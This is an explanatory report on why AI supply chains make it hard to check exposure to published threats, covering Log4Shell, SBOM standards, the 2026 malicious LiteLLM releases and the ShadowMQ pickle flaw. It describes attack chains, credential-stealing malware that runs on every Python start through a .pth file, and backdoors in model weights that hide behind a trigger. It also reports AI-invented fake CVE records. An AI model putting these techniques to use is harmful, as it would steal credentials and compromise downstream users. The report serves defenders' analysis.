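# AI supply chain opacity and the difficulty of telling whether a system is affected by a known threat

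## How defenders check whether a published flaw affects them

An AI system's supply chain consists of the components used to build and run it, and the people and companies that make them. The components include ordinary code libraries, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), the training data, the written instructions the model receives, and often a model that runs on another company's computers. Most organisations that use AI make few of these parts themselves, and suppliers often disclose little about the rest.

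The opacity of the AI supply chain becomes a practical problem when someone publishes details of a threat to one part of a system, such as a flaw in a library or a malicious file on a site where developers share models. Every organisation that might have that part then has to find out whether it does, and whether the threat matters. An exposure check is the process of working out whether a published threat affects a given system. Security teams run exposure checks on ordinary software all the time, and their tools are the natural starting point for AI systems, though they work less well than an outsider might expect.

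To check ordinary software, defenders start from an advisory, a public notice that describes a flaw or a malicious component and lists the affected products or versions. They then need to answer four questions.

1. Does the advisory identify the component precisely enough to search for it?
2. Is that component in my inventory?
3. Is my version in the affected range?
4. Can an attacker reach the flawed code in my configuration?

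A "no" to question 2, 3 or 4 ends the check, so a wrong "no" is more serious than a wrong "yes", which only creates unnecessary work. For example, a team that wrongly believes it lacks the component does not check the version, and the vulnerable system keeps running unexamined. The reliability of the check therefore depends heavily on the evidence for each "no".

### Log4Shell, step by step

In December 2021, nearly every organisation with a network had to check at the same time whether it was exposed to a flaw known as Log4Shell. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to write their logs. In July 2013, the volunteers who maintain Log4j had accepted a feature that let a log message trigger a look-up on a directory server. An attacker who could get a specially formed string into a log, for instance by typing it into a field that the program recorded, could use this feature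 to make Log4j fetch code from a server the attacker chose and run it. A security engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The details leaked on 9 December, and a day later the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, released a corrected version.

The main account of what followed is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

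Identifying the component was the easy part. On 10 December Apache published a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each record has a unique number, in this case CVE-2021-44228. Vectra AI's *CVE explained* explains that before the catalogue existed, one flaw might have had different names in different scanners and patch bulletins. The catalogue began with 321 records in 1999 and had more than 240,000 by October 2024, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* (2024). Software vendors, research groups and other organisations assign the numbers, each within its own scope.

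A CVE number identifies a flaw. An automated search for affected software also needs a name for the component, and two naming schemes are in common use. A CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) string gives a vendor, product and version; for one vulnerable release of Log4j it begins `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1`. A package URL, or purl, gives the package system from which developers download the component, then the package's name and version, as in `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`. One CPE product name can correspond to several packages. Apache distributes Log4j as several packages, and only log4j-core contained the flaw, so a search on the product name alone also flags programs that use only the unaffected log4j-api package.

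Defenders checking for the Log4j flaw often had trouble identifying which of their software contained the library. Modern programs rely on dependencies, components that a piece of software needs. Many of these are transitive, meaning that another dependency brings them in, so a developer who never chose Log4j could still ship it. The usual tool for finding such components is a dependency scanner, which reads the files where developers declare what their program uses, or inspects the finished program, and then looks up each component in a vulnerability database. Scanners often missed Log4j because Java developers commonly pack one archive inside another, and a scanner that opens only the outer archive, or reads only the declared list, misses anything packed inside it. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other software routinely embedded the library, often without the knowledge of the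 people who later integrated or operated that software, and that common scanning approaches had trouble finding it.

Organisations often could not scan products they had bought, so they had to ask the vendors, who were searching too. Apache could not help because open-source projects do not normally know who uses their code. The Board noted that there was no comprehensive "customer list" for Log4j, or even a list of the products that contained it. A customer could therefore be waiting for a vendor who was waiting for another vendor. On 13 December CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, opened a public list of vulnerable products on the code-sharing site GitHub, to which researchers and vendors contributed. Stakeholders told the Board that the list was useful, but volunteers and officials had to assemble it from scratch after the attacks had begun.

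A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. With an SBOM for each product, an organisation could search for log4j-core and find out within minutes which products contained it. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke with groups representing organisations that were using SBOMs, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The Board attributed this to inconsistent field descriptions, missing version information and a lack of automation on the receiving side. Its evidence covers SBOMs as they were in 2022 and doesn't show how well a complete set would have worked.

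Without inventories, people had to check for Log4j by hand. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, or about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. That figure includes patching, so it overstates the time spent checking for exposure. The organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j, but the Board found few that could respond this way as quickly as the flaw required.

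An exposure check is valid only for the date on which someone runs it, because researchers may later find further flaws. The flawed feature entered Log4j in 2013 in a test release, 2.0-beta9, and the first corrected release was 2.15.0, so in principle a team only had to compare its version with those two. Researchers then found further flaws that required upgrades to 2.16.0 (14 December), 2.17.0 (18 December) and 2.17.1 (28 December). If a team upgraded to 2.15.0 on the first day and recorded itself as safe, its record was out of date four days later. The old 1.2 series, which lacked the 2013 feature, turned out to have a related flaw of its own.

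Version numbers can also cause false alarms. Some engineers could not upgrade quickly, so they deleted only the file in the library that held the dangerous look-up code. A scanner that compares version numbers will still report that copy as vulnerable.

Finally, defenders check reachability, which is whether an attacker can get to the flaw and trigger it. To exploit Log4Shell, an attacker needed some way to get text into a log, and the look-up feature had to be switched on. Even if both conditions were met, a firewall that stopped the server from making outgoing connections could block the attack. The US vulnerability database gave Log4Shell the maximum severity score of 10.0, but the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that such scores do not reflect a particular organisation's exposure or operations.

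A customer can rarely determine reachability for a product whose code it cannot see. The supplier can, and it can share the answer in a machine-readable VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which marks the product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for a given vulnerability. A "not affected" statement can include a reason, for example that the vulnerable code is present but never runs. These statements can save customers a great deal of effort if suppliers do the analysis properly and every supplier in the chain publishes statements that customers' tools can find. The CVE Program's May newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), described a pilot that would attach similar product-status information from downstream suppliers to the CVE record.

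The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for a decade or longer. It did not learn of any significant attack on critical infrastructure, and exploitation seemed lower than many experts had predicted. It had limited confidence in this because many organisations collected no data on exploitation and there was no central repository of Log4j breaches.

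### What a parts list must now contain

The standard for SBOMs has improved since then. On 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies, from 14 countries in all, issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces a US government document from 2021. Several of its changes relate directly to what went wrong with Log4j.

The largest change is in how many layers of dependencies a software bill of materials (SBOM) must cover. The 2021 guidance asked only for top-level dependencies, so an SBOM that followed it would have missed Log4j wherever another component had brought it in. CISA and its partners now ask for every component, including transitive dependencies. Their stated purpose is to let recipients conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the vulnerable component.

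Each component should also have at least one identifier, such as a CPE string or a purl, and a hash, which is a short value computed from a file that changes if the file changes. A defender can compare hashes to tell whether two copies are identical, whatever their labels. Where information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld, because a customer can press a supplier for information the supplier is withholding. If a developer pasted code from another project, the SBOM's author may list it as though it were a named copy of that project so that a search for the original still finds it, but this depends on somebody remembering that the code was copied.

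The weak point of checking a software bill of materials (SBOM) is verifying the list itself. If defenders rule out a flaw because the SBOM doesn't list the affected component, their conclusion is only as reliable as the list is complete, and CISA and its partners put ways of measuring accuracy and completeness outside their document's scope. The digital signature they now ask for establishes who made the SBOM and that nobody has altered it, but a signed list can still be wrong. To check completeness, they suggest sources such as tools that analyse the finished program and may detect unlisted components, which brings back some of the scanning problem that an SBOM was meant to remove.

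The document refines what organisations should produce and request, but it is not binding. Legal obligations come from laws such as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

### More flaws, and less said about each

While inventories have been improving, the number of flaws to check against them has grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the CVE Program's records, has about 109,000 records published between 1 January and 5 December 2026, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025. November 2026 alone had 17,223, compared with a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025. Vectra AI put the whole CVE catalogue at more than 308,000 entries after 2025, so it must now be above 400,000.

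Forecasters underestimated how many CVEs would be published in 2026. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reports that in February an international association of incident response teams gave a median estimate of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval reaching 117,673. By June the forecast had risen only slightly, judging by the title of Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). If December matches November, the year's total will exceed the top of the February interval.

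AI tools that find flaws probably explain much of the growth. It accelerated after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. The Next Web (2026) reported that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update and credited AI discovery for the surge. Oracle patched 1,449 that month, up from 309 a year earlier.

It is harder to say how much of the growth AI accounts for. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that were credited to AI-assisted discovery (CyberScoop, 2026). Epoch AI's monthly totals show about 11,300 more records in that half-year than in the first half of 2025, so the credited finds would cover less than a tenth of the increase. Many finders may not mention that they used AI, or more people may be looking for flaws. In a separate note on severe flaws,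 Epoch AI (2026) lists more searching and easier discovery as possible causes. Poleg cautions in *Software vulnerabilities published per month* that CVE counts measure reporting activity, not how insecure software is.

For a defender, the workload matters more than its cause. VulnCheck found that AI-discovered flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others, at about 1.3%. But if the number of flaws doubles and that rate holds, twice as many will be exploited, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

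The growth has overwhelmed the people who make CVE records usable. A bare record may contain little more than a description. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has long enriched records with severity scores and machine-readable lists of affected products. Many scanners depend on those lists to connect a flaw to a component. On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. NIST now gives priority to flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact. It lists the rest as "lowest priority", with no date for enrichment, and has moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled"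 category. Users can ask for a particular record to be enriched by email. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, who told a conference on the day of the announcement that "our ability to keep up is just not there". At its 2025 pace, NIST could have enriched fewer than two in five of the records published so far in 2026.

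One measure of the decline is the share of new records to which the NVD has given its own severity score. It fell from over 90% in early 2024 to around an eighth by July 2026, according to Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*. Poleg attributes the fall to volume, because the number of scores each month stayed roughly constant while publications tripled, but tripling alone would bring 90% down only to about 30%. The rest of the fall probably comes from another change NIST announced in April, which was to stop routinely scoring flaws that the submitting organisation has already scored. Most records still carry a score from whoever reported them. For an exposure check, the most important part of a record is its product list, which Poleg's series does not measure.

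If a vulnerability record has no CPE string to identify the affected products, a scanner that matches on that string returns nothing, and on a dashboard this looks the same as a result showing that the system is unaffected. The organisation that assigns a CVE number can supply the product details itself, and some do so reliably. In May 2026, the CVE Program's recognition list for organisations that enrich their own records had 261 names, out of more than 500 organisations that can assign numbers. NIST has also begun to reconsider the naming schemes. In August it asked for public comment on, among other things, whether current vulnerability identifiers and product names are sufficient for an AI-driven environment, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

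AI also produces false records. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The false records still reached the US database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. Each one leads defenders to check their systems for a flaw that does not exist, at a time when there are fewer analysts per record to catch the error.

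### The parts of an AI system

The components discussed so far have all been code, and AI systems contain a lot of it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects that people use in production for data collection, training, running models and the underlying infrastructure. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Because the set spans the whole life of an AI system, a company that only runs a finished model would have less code to check. The usual exposure check applies to all of this code, with the usual difficulties.

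The other parts are less familiar to the tools.

| Part | What it is | Can a person read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code libraries | Software for preparing data, training models and running them | Yes, if the source is available |
| Weights | The learned numbers of a model, in one or more files | No |
| Datasets | Text, images or records for training and testing | Item by item, but often far too large to read through |
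| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model | No |
| Prompts | Written instructions that the system gives the model | Yes, though the effect depends on the model |
| Retrieval indexes | Searchable stores of documents from which the system fetches text while it runs | The documents yes, the numerical form used for searching no |
| Tools | Programs and outside services that the model can call | Yes for local code, usually not for remote services |
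| Hosted models | Models that run on a provider's computers, which customers reach over a network interface | No, and the customer does not have the files |

The right-hand column follows Cesarano and Monperrus's distinction between symbolic and trained artifacts. A symbolic artifact specifies behaviour through explicit logic that a person or a machine wrote. Examples include training scripts, container images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run) and prompt templates. Defenders can learn what a symbolic artifact does by inspecting its contents or regenerating it from source. A trained artifact encodes behaviour in numbers that emerged from data, an optimisation procedure and some randomness. Examples include weights and the things people make from them, such as adapters, merged models and compressed versions. Inspection alone does not reveal how a trained artifact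 will behave.

This distinction is less clear in practice. A prompt is readable, but two models can respond to it differently, so reading it tells a defender less than reading a script would. Datasets don't fit either class well. The distinction is clear for weights, though, and it changes what a defender can learn from a file.

A defender who has the hash of a harmful weights file can check whether their own copy is the same file, as with a software library. A different hash does not rule out the harmful behaviour, because further training changes the file but may leave the behaviour in place. With conventional software, a second party can often rebuild the program from its source and confirm that the hashes match, which ties the program to code that people can read. But training generally does not produce the same file twice, even from the same data and scripts, so a matching hash shows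 that two copies of a weights file are identical, not that the file came from the process its maker describes.

Checking reachability differs even more between conventional software and AI models. With Log4Shell, an engineer could delete one file and know that the dangerous look-up was gone, but a model's weights contain no equivalent file. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A defender can test the model on many inputs and still miss the backdoor, because the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

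Versions pose a different problem because parts of an AI system depend on one another in ways that no package tool enforces. Cesarano and Monperrus call these dependencies undeclared behavioural couplings. An adapter works properly only with the base model it was trained for. A retrieval index has to be searched with the same model that converted its documents into numbers. A prompt may assume that the model replies in a certain format. Replacing one part may make another misbehave even though the second part's version number stays the same, so a list of correct versions does not establish how the assembled system behaves. Some parts have no dependable version number. The operator of an outside data source, for example, can change its content or format without issuing anything that the systems using it would detect as a new release.

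In the 2026 standard for SBOMs, CISA and its partners state that the minimum elements apply to AI software and that AI systems may need more. They add no elements for AI, and instead refer readers to separate guidance on an AI bill of materials that the G7 countries' agencies had published in May. The standard allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code, and it defines the component hash as the hash of an executable file. On a plain reading, a supplier could omit the weights, the training data and the prompts from its SBOM and still meet the standard. The rule that a recipient may treat an unlisted component as absent would then be unsafe for those parts.

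## Malicious releases of the LiteLLM package in 2026

LiteLLM is ordinary code, which existing inventory tools handle better than any other part of an AI system. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026, and both times a team could run a reasonable-looking exposure check and wrongly conclude that its systems were unaffected.

LiteLLM lets a Python program call more than 100 language models in one common format, according to its documentation. Without such a tool, a developer who switches to another company's model has to rewrite the code that sends requests and reads replies. Many teams also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a central server that forwards an organisation's requests to outside models and tracks spending. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the gateway stores the access keys for every provider, so anyone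 who breaks into it can get them all. Developers download the package roughly 3 million times a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). Its developer, BerriAI, also uses LiteLLM as its company name.

### The attack of 24 March

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free tool that developers use to scan their own software for known flaws. On 19 March, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers redirected the version labels on a Trivy add-on for GitHub to a malicious release. Any project that then requested the add-on by one of those labels ran the attackers' code.

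LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy, a security scanner, in the automated process that builds and publishes their package. Three days after the attack, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer said they understood that process to have three weaknesses (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The build did not pin Trivy to one exact version, so new releases could install automatically. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which a malicious scanner could read.

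With a stolen password, the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public site from which Python developers download packages.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:39 | Attackers publish version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
| 11:25 | PyPI quarantines both |
| 12:30 | The first public warning, which had named only 1.82.8, adds 1.82.7 |
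| 16:15 | A formal advisory appears |

The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys to other servers, and sent them to the attackers. If it was running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, it tried to install itself on every machine in the cluster.

An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, noticed the attack because a computer crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware started a new Python process, which set off the malware again, and so on until the machine failed. Without this bug in the malware, the two versions would probably have stayed up for longer than 46 minutes. LiteLLM had arrived as a transitive dependency of a plugin inside Cursor, an AI code editor, and the engineer had not chosen to install it that day.

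Interference also made it harder to find information about the attack that afternoon. Hundreds of bots posted on the public GitHub page where developers were discussing it, and someone using the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned".

### Running the check

OSV's advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), identified the component precisely, listing two affected versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), sent to a security mailing list the next day, contains a copy of the advisory that includes the package URL, `pkg:pypi/litellm`. Unlike with Log4Shell, defenders did not have to track a changing range of affected versions. However, the advisory came almost five hours after PyPI had quarantined the packages. Its only alias in Schaumann's copy is a number from a database of malicious packages, so a scanner that matched only CVE records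 could have missed it.

It was harder to tell whether a system contained LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that AI agent frameworks, MCP servers (programs that connect AI models to outside tools), and tools for coordinating several models could have installed the package. A team could have received a malicious version without knowing that its system used LiteLLM.

Defenders also needed to know what had been on each machine between 10:39 and 11:25 on 24 March, because a malicious package can steal data within seconds. For Log4Shell, the main question was which version a system contained at the time of the check. The first command that LiteLLM suggested, `pip show litellm`, prints only the currently installed version, so a developer who received 1.82.8 in the morning and upgraded in the evening would see a clean version. Many companies also build their software on temporary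 machines that they delete after each job, which leaves nothing to inspect. An SBOM for the finished product would not settle the matter either, because it does not cover the laptop or build machine where the theft took place.

Old build logs are the best remaining evidence. LiteLLM published two scripts, contributed by outside developers, that search an organisation's GitHub or GitLab logs for the two bad versions. The scripts are useful, but they can miss affected builds in at least two ways. If the service refuses access to a log or no longer has it, the scripts treat the log as empty and report no match, as they would for a clean log. Their default search also ends at 12:44 UTC, whereas LiteLLM's notice counts anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 as possibly affected. The longer period seems sensible, because a company's private copy of PyPI can keep supplying a package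 after PyPI has withdrawn it.

A team that knows which version it had can easily compare it with the advisory. Determining whether the malicious code could have run is harder because the two versions started it differently. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), both contained a payload in the file that runs the gateway, and this payload ran only when a program imported the gateway module. A developer who had 1.82.7 and used LiteLLM only as a library to call models would not have triggered it.

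Version 1.82.8 contained an extra file, `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads files of this type whenever it starts and runs any line in them that begins with `import`. Any Python program on the machine could therefore trigger the malware, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. FutureSearch states that installing the package was enough to trigger it, because pip, the standard installer, runs on Python. If installation did not trigger it, the next Python program to start would have.

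According to the OSV advisory, the malicious code runs when a program imports any module from the package. This is too broad for version 1.82.7 and would create some unnecessary work. It is also too narrow for 1.82.8, so a team that had installed that version but never imported it could wrongly conclude from the advisory that the malware had not run.

The stolen credentials keep working after the package is removed, until someone replaces them, and the malware also tried to install a separate program that would survive the removal. A team that cannot reconstruct what it had installed can still replace every password and key that the machine could read. This is laborious, but it can be done without logs.

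### Exposed packages and infected machines

In *LiteLLM Hack*, FutureSearch tried to measure how far the malicious versions could have spread. It searched PyPI's public data for every package that listed LiteLLM as a dependency, found 2,337, and checked which LiteLLM versions each one accepted. According to FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?*, the analysis used each package's latest release as of 11:25 UTC on the day of the attack. Many maintainers changed which versions they accepted afterwards, so the same search a week later would have found less exposure.

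| Rule for LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Allowed a malicious version? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | `litellm` | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, set too high to help | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum version that excluded both | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | No |
| Pinned to a safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | No |

In total, 2,054 packages (88%) would have accepted a malicious version, and FutureSearch calls these "exposed". Of those, 1,671 set no upper limit on the version. The remaining 283 packages had rules that kept the malicious versions out. (By coincidence, 283 is also the number of packages with no rule.)

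The 88% of packages that were exposed would have allowed an installer to choose a malicious version, but an infection also required somebody to run a fresh installation during those 46 minutes. Some of the 2,054 packages may have had no new users that morning. Others had users with a lock file, which records the exact versions a project used last time and makes the installer use them again. If the lock file was older than the attack and nobody regenerated it, the project was safe even if its rule had no upper limit. But a lock file protects only the project that keeps it. If that project is a library, people who install it elsewhere get whatever version its published rule allows.

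Download counts are a closer measure of actual harm. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions (14,532 of 1.82.7 and 32,464 of 1.82.8). At InfoQ's figure of 3 million downloads a day, LiteLLM would normally have about 96,000 in 46 minutes, so very roughly half of the people and machines that downloaded the package in that time may have received malware. Downloads of safe versions came disproportionately through uv, a newer installer that people often use with lock files, which is consistent with lock files having helped.

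FutureSearch counts the 23,142 downloads of 1.82.8 through pip as 23,142 environments where the malware ran. That is probably too confident. Download logs show only that someone fetched a file, possibly to copy or inspect it without installing it. One company's build system can also download a package hundreds of times in an hour. But the logs leave out installations from private copies of PyPI. Nobody has a good count of the organisations that lost credentials.

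The count of exposed packages could also be too low, because FutureSearch traced only packages that depend on LiteLLM directly. If a popular framework accepted any version of LiteLLM, everything built on that framework could have received the malware too. Across the 48 open-source AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, at least 6,800 of the 11,508 packages are indirect dependencies that none of the projects requested by name.

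If one package in 10,000 had a malicious release each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, an organisation that used all 11,508 packages in the stack would face about one such release a year. Each time, it would have to work out whether it had installed the package during the short period when the malicious version was available. Even a complete list of those packages might not have mentioned Trivy, where the March attack started, because Trivy ran while LiteLLM's developers built the package and was not shipped with it.

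### Why the malicious mistralai package did not affect LiteLLM

In May, LiteLLM's developers had to check whether their own product was affected by an attack on other packages. On 11 May, the security company Aikido found that attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the malicious releases was version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the library that the AI company Mistral supplies for calling its models. LiteLLM also sends requests to Mistral's models, so its users had reason to worry.

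LiteLLM published a notice the next day saying the attack had not affected it. LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's servers and neither installs nor imports the `mistralai` package. According to the notice, the malware ran only when a program imported that package.

A VEX statement records this kind of reasoning. LiteLLM published it in a blog post instead, so each customer had to find and read the post. Anyone who doubted the claim could at least search LiteLLM's public code for the import, which customers of a closed product cannot do.

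The notice relies on two facts, that LiteLLM does not install the package and that it never imports it. The first is much stronger, because if the package is not installed, it does not matter how the malware starts. If LiteLLM had installed the package but never imported it, its safety would have depended on the trigger the attackers chose. Not importing the package would have been no defence against the trigger that other attackers had used in LiteLLM 1.82.8 seven weeks earlier.

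A "not affected" status also covers only the product it names. As the notice pointed out, someone who ran LiteLLM might have installed `mistralai` 2.4.6 on the same machine for their own code. That machine would be infected even though the statement about LiteLLM was true.

### A malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify that a release had come from the company, even if somebody stole the publishing passwords again. The company began signing the container images that many customers use to run the gateway. FutureSearch had recommended a related measure, in which PyPI accepts uploads only from a project's own automated workflow. FutureSearch argued that this would have prevented the March attack, because the attackers would have had to take over the workflow, not just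 steal a password.

On 21 October 2026 an attacker took over the workflow. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when a file containing the master key to one of the company's internal AI agent systems was mistakenly added to a public repository. Staff quickly removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a login token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The attacker then used the owner's access to steal two engineers' tokens.

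The attacker then changed the company's release tool so that it fetched its code from a malicious repository. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier the same week, the company had relaxed that rule to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang notes that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

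The company said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October, 1.107.0, so the file had a genuine signature. A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the signing system signed this exact file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the file is harmless or that it contains the code the developers wrote.

LiteLLM changed how it signs container images in November. Users now check that an image came from a particular release workflow, rather than checking it against a stored key. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) identifies this workflow as the one in the company's `project-releaser` repository. The change removes a key that someone could steal. But the attacker in October altered the company's release repository and then ran its release process, and a malicious image made that way would probably pass the new check too.

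Comparing the package with the public source code revealed more than the signature did. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the package did not match the GitHub code with the same version label. It matched a later state of the code, except for an added folder of malware and edits to five files. One of those edits was a single line that told the build tool to include the folder, and that line appeared in no public version of the code. Automating this kind of comparison is harder than it sounds, because the other four edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier, legitimate releases. A tool that flagged every mismatch would have flagged those releases too.

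Users could check their exposure more easily than in March in one respect, because both malicious components ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, regardless of how a team used LiteLLM. One component stole credentials. The other repeated the theft every hour and downloaded and ran any further code the attacker supplied.

In other respects the check was harder. PyPI offered the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, more than twice as long as in March. The container images stayed up until 14:20, because it was early morning in California and the company had to wake the people with access to the container registry. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the images under the labels `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` as well as `v1.107.0`. The first three labels move to a new image whenever the developers publish one. A team that ran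 `main-stable` may never have seen the number 1.107.0, and an inventory that recorded only the label could not show which image it pointed to at noon on 21 October. The team would need the image's hash, or a log of when its servers last fetched a copy.

Relying on the conclusions from March would also have misled users in October. In March, LiteLLM told users of its official container image that they were safe, because the image pinned its dependencies and did not use the PyPI package. In October, the official image was among the artifacts that carried the malware.

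PyTorchKR advises affected users to delete the malicious files by hand before installing a clean version with pip, presumably because pip is itself a Python program and running it would start the malware again.

### Fixes that some customers receive first

While the attacker was inside its systems, LiteLLM was trying a different way to release security fixes. On 6 October the company had finished a fix for a critical flaw that let anyone who could reach a gateway over the network become its administrator without logging in. The flaw affected only customers with a paid enterprise licence. The company put the corrected versions in a private registry, a download site that requires a password, and tried to notify every enterprise customer before releasing the fix and the advisory to the public on 27 October.

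LiteLLM (2026) explains that when a developer publishes a security fix for open-source software, anyone can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. This used to take skill and time, but an attacker can now ask an AI model to do it as soon as the new version appears. The company therefore assumes that attacks follow the release of a fix rather than the security advisory. Giving customers the fix privately lets them upgrade before everyone else can compare the code.

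The argument is plausible, and the company considers the pilot a success. It also reports that the hardest part was making sure every affected customer knew about the fix and had installed it, and that this kept the fix secret a week longer than planned. The final post asked enterprise customers who had received no notice to get in touch, so even a paying customer could not assume that no notice meant it was unaffected.

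Private release also strained the people who publish the software, who had to build, test and publish every version twice and spent most of the three weeks doing so. This probably added to the pressure for faster releases that led the company to relax its approval rule just before the October attack. But customers who got their software from the private registry did not receive the malicious version 1.107.0.

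People without access cannot begin to check whether they are exposed. They have no advisory to start from, and a scanner will report a vulnerable version as clean. The same is true of any unpublished flaw, and developers have long kept flaws secret while they prepare a fix. Here, however, the fix is finished and many organisations hold copies of it. Any of them could leak it, and an attacker who obtained a copy could make the comparison that the secrecy was meant to prevent. Users outside the group would then face attacks with neither a patch nor a warning.

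The flaw in the October pilot did not affect open-source users, so the pilot did not put them in that position, but later fixes may. LiteLLM opened a permanent private registry on 12 November and announced on 23 November that the security company Trail of Bits had finished a review of its code. LiteLLM will release most of the resulting fixes directly to the public, but fixes for the most severe flaws will go to the private registry first. When LiteLLM announced the registry in October, it was still considering how to give open-source users access. It has promised to publish every fix eventually.

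Vulnerability databases can lag behind public fixes. On 6 December, a CVE record appeared for a flaw that lets an attacker read files from a LiteLLM gateway without logging in. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lists four corrected versions, the same four that LiteLLM released to the public on 27 October. It is unclear whether this is the flaw from the pilot or another one that those versions also fixed. Either way, upgrading in October already protected a team, but anyone waiting for a CVE record had nothing to match against for 40 days.

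## Vulnerable code copied between AI model servers

The advisories for LiteLLM named a package and its bad versions, so defenders knew what to search for. ShadowMQ, a flaw that the security company Oligo Security disclosed in November 2025, is harder to look up because it belongs to no single package. It is an unsafe way of receiving data over a network, and Oligo found it in six programs that run AI models. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) traced part of the spread to developers who copied code files from one project into another.

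### How the flaw works

Most of the affected programs are model servers, which load a model's weights and answer requests from users or other software. A large model often runs on several processors or machines at once, and its processes have to exchange data quickly. The affected programs used ZeroMQ, a free messaging library, for this.

ZeroMQ carries raw bytes, so the sender has to convert its data into bytes and the receiver has to convert them back. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickled message contains data and instructions for rebuilding the original objects, and Python carries out those instructions as it loads the message. An attacker can write instructions that run any command. The Python version of ZeroMQ, pyzmq, has a function called `recv_pyobj` that unpickles whatever it receives. If a program calls this function on a connection that doesn't check who is sending,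 anyone who can deliver a message can run code on the machine.

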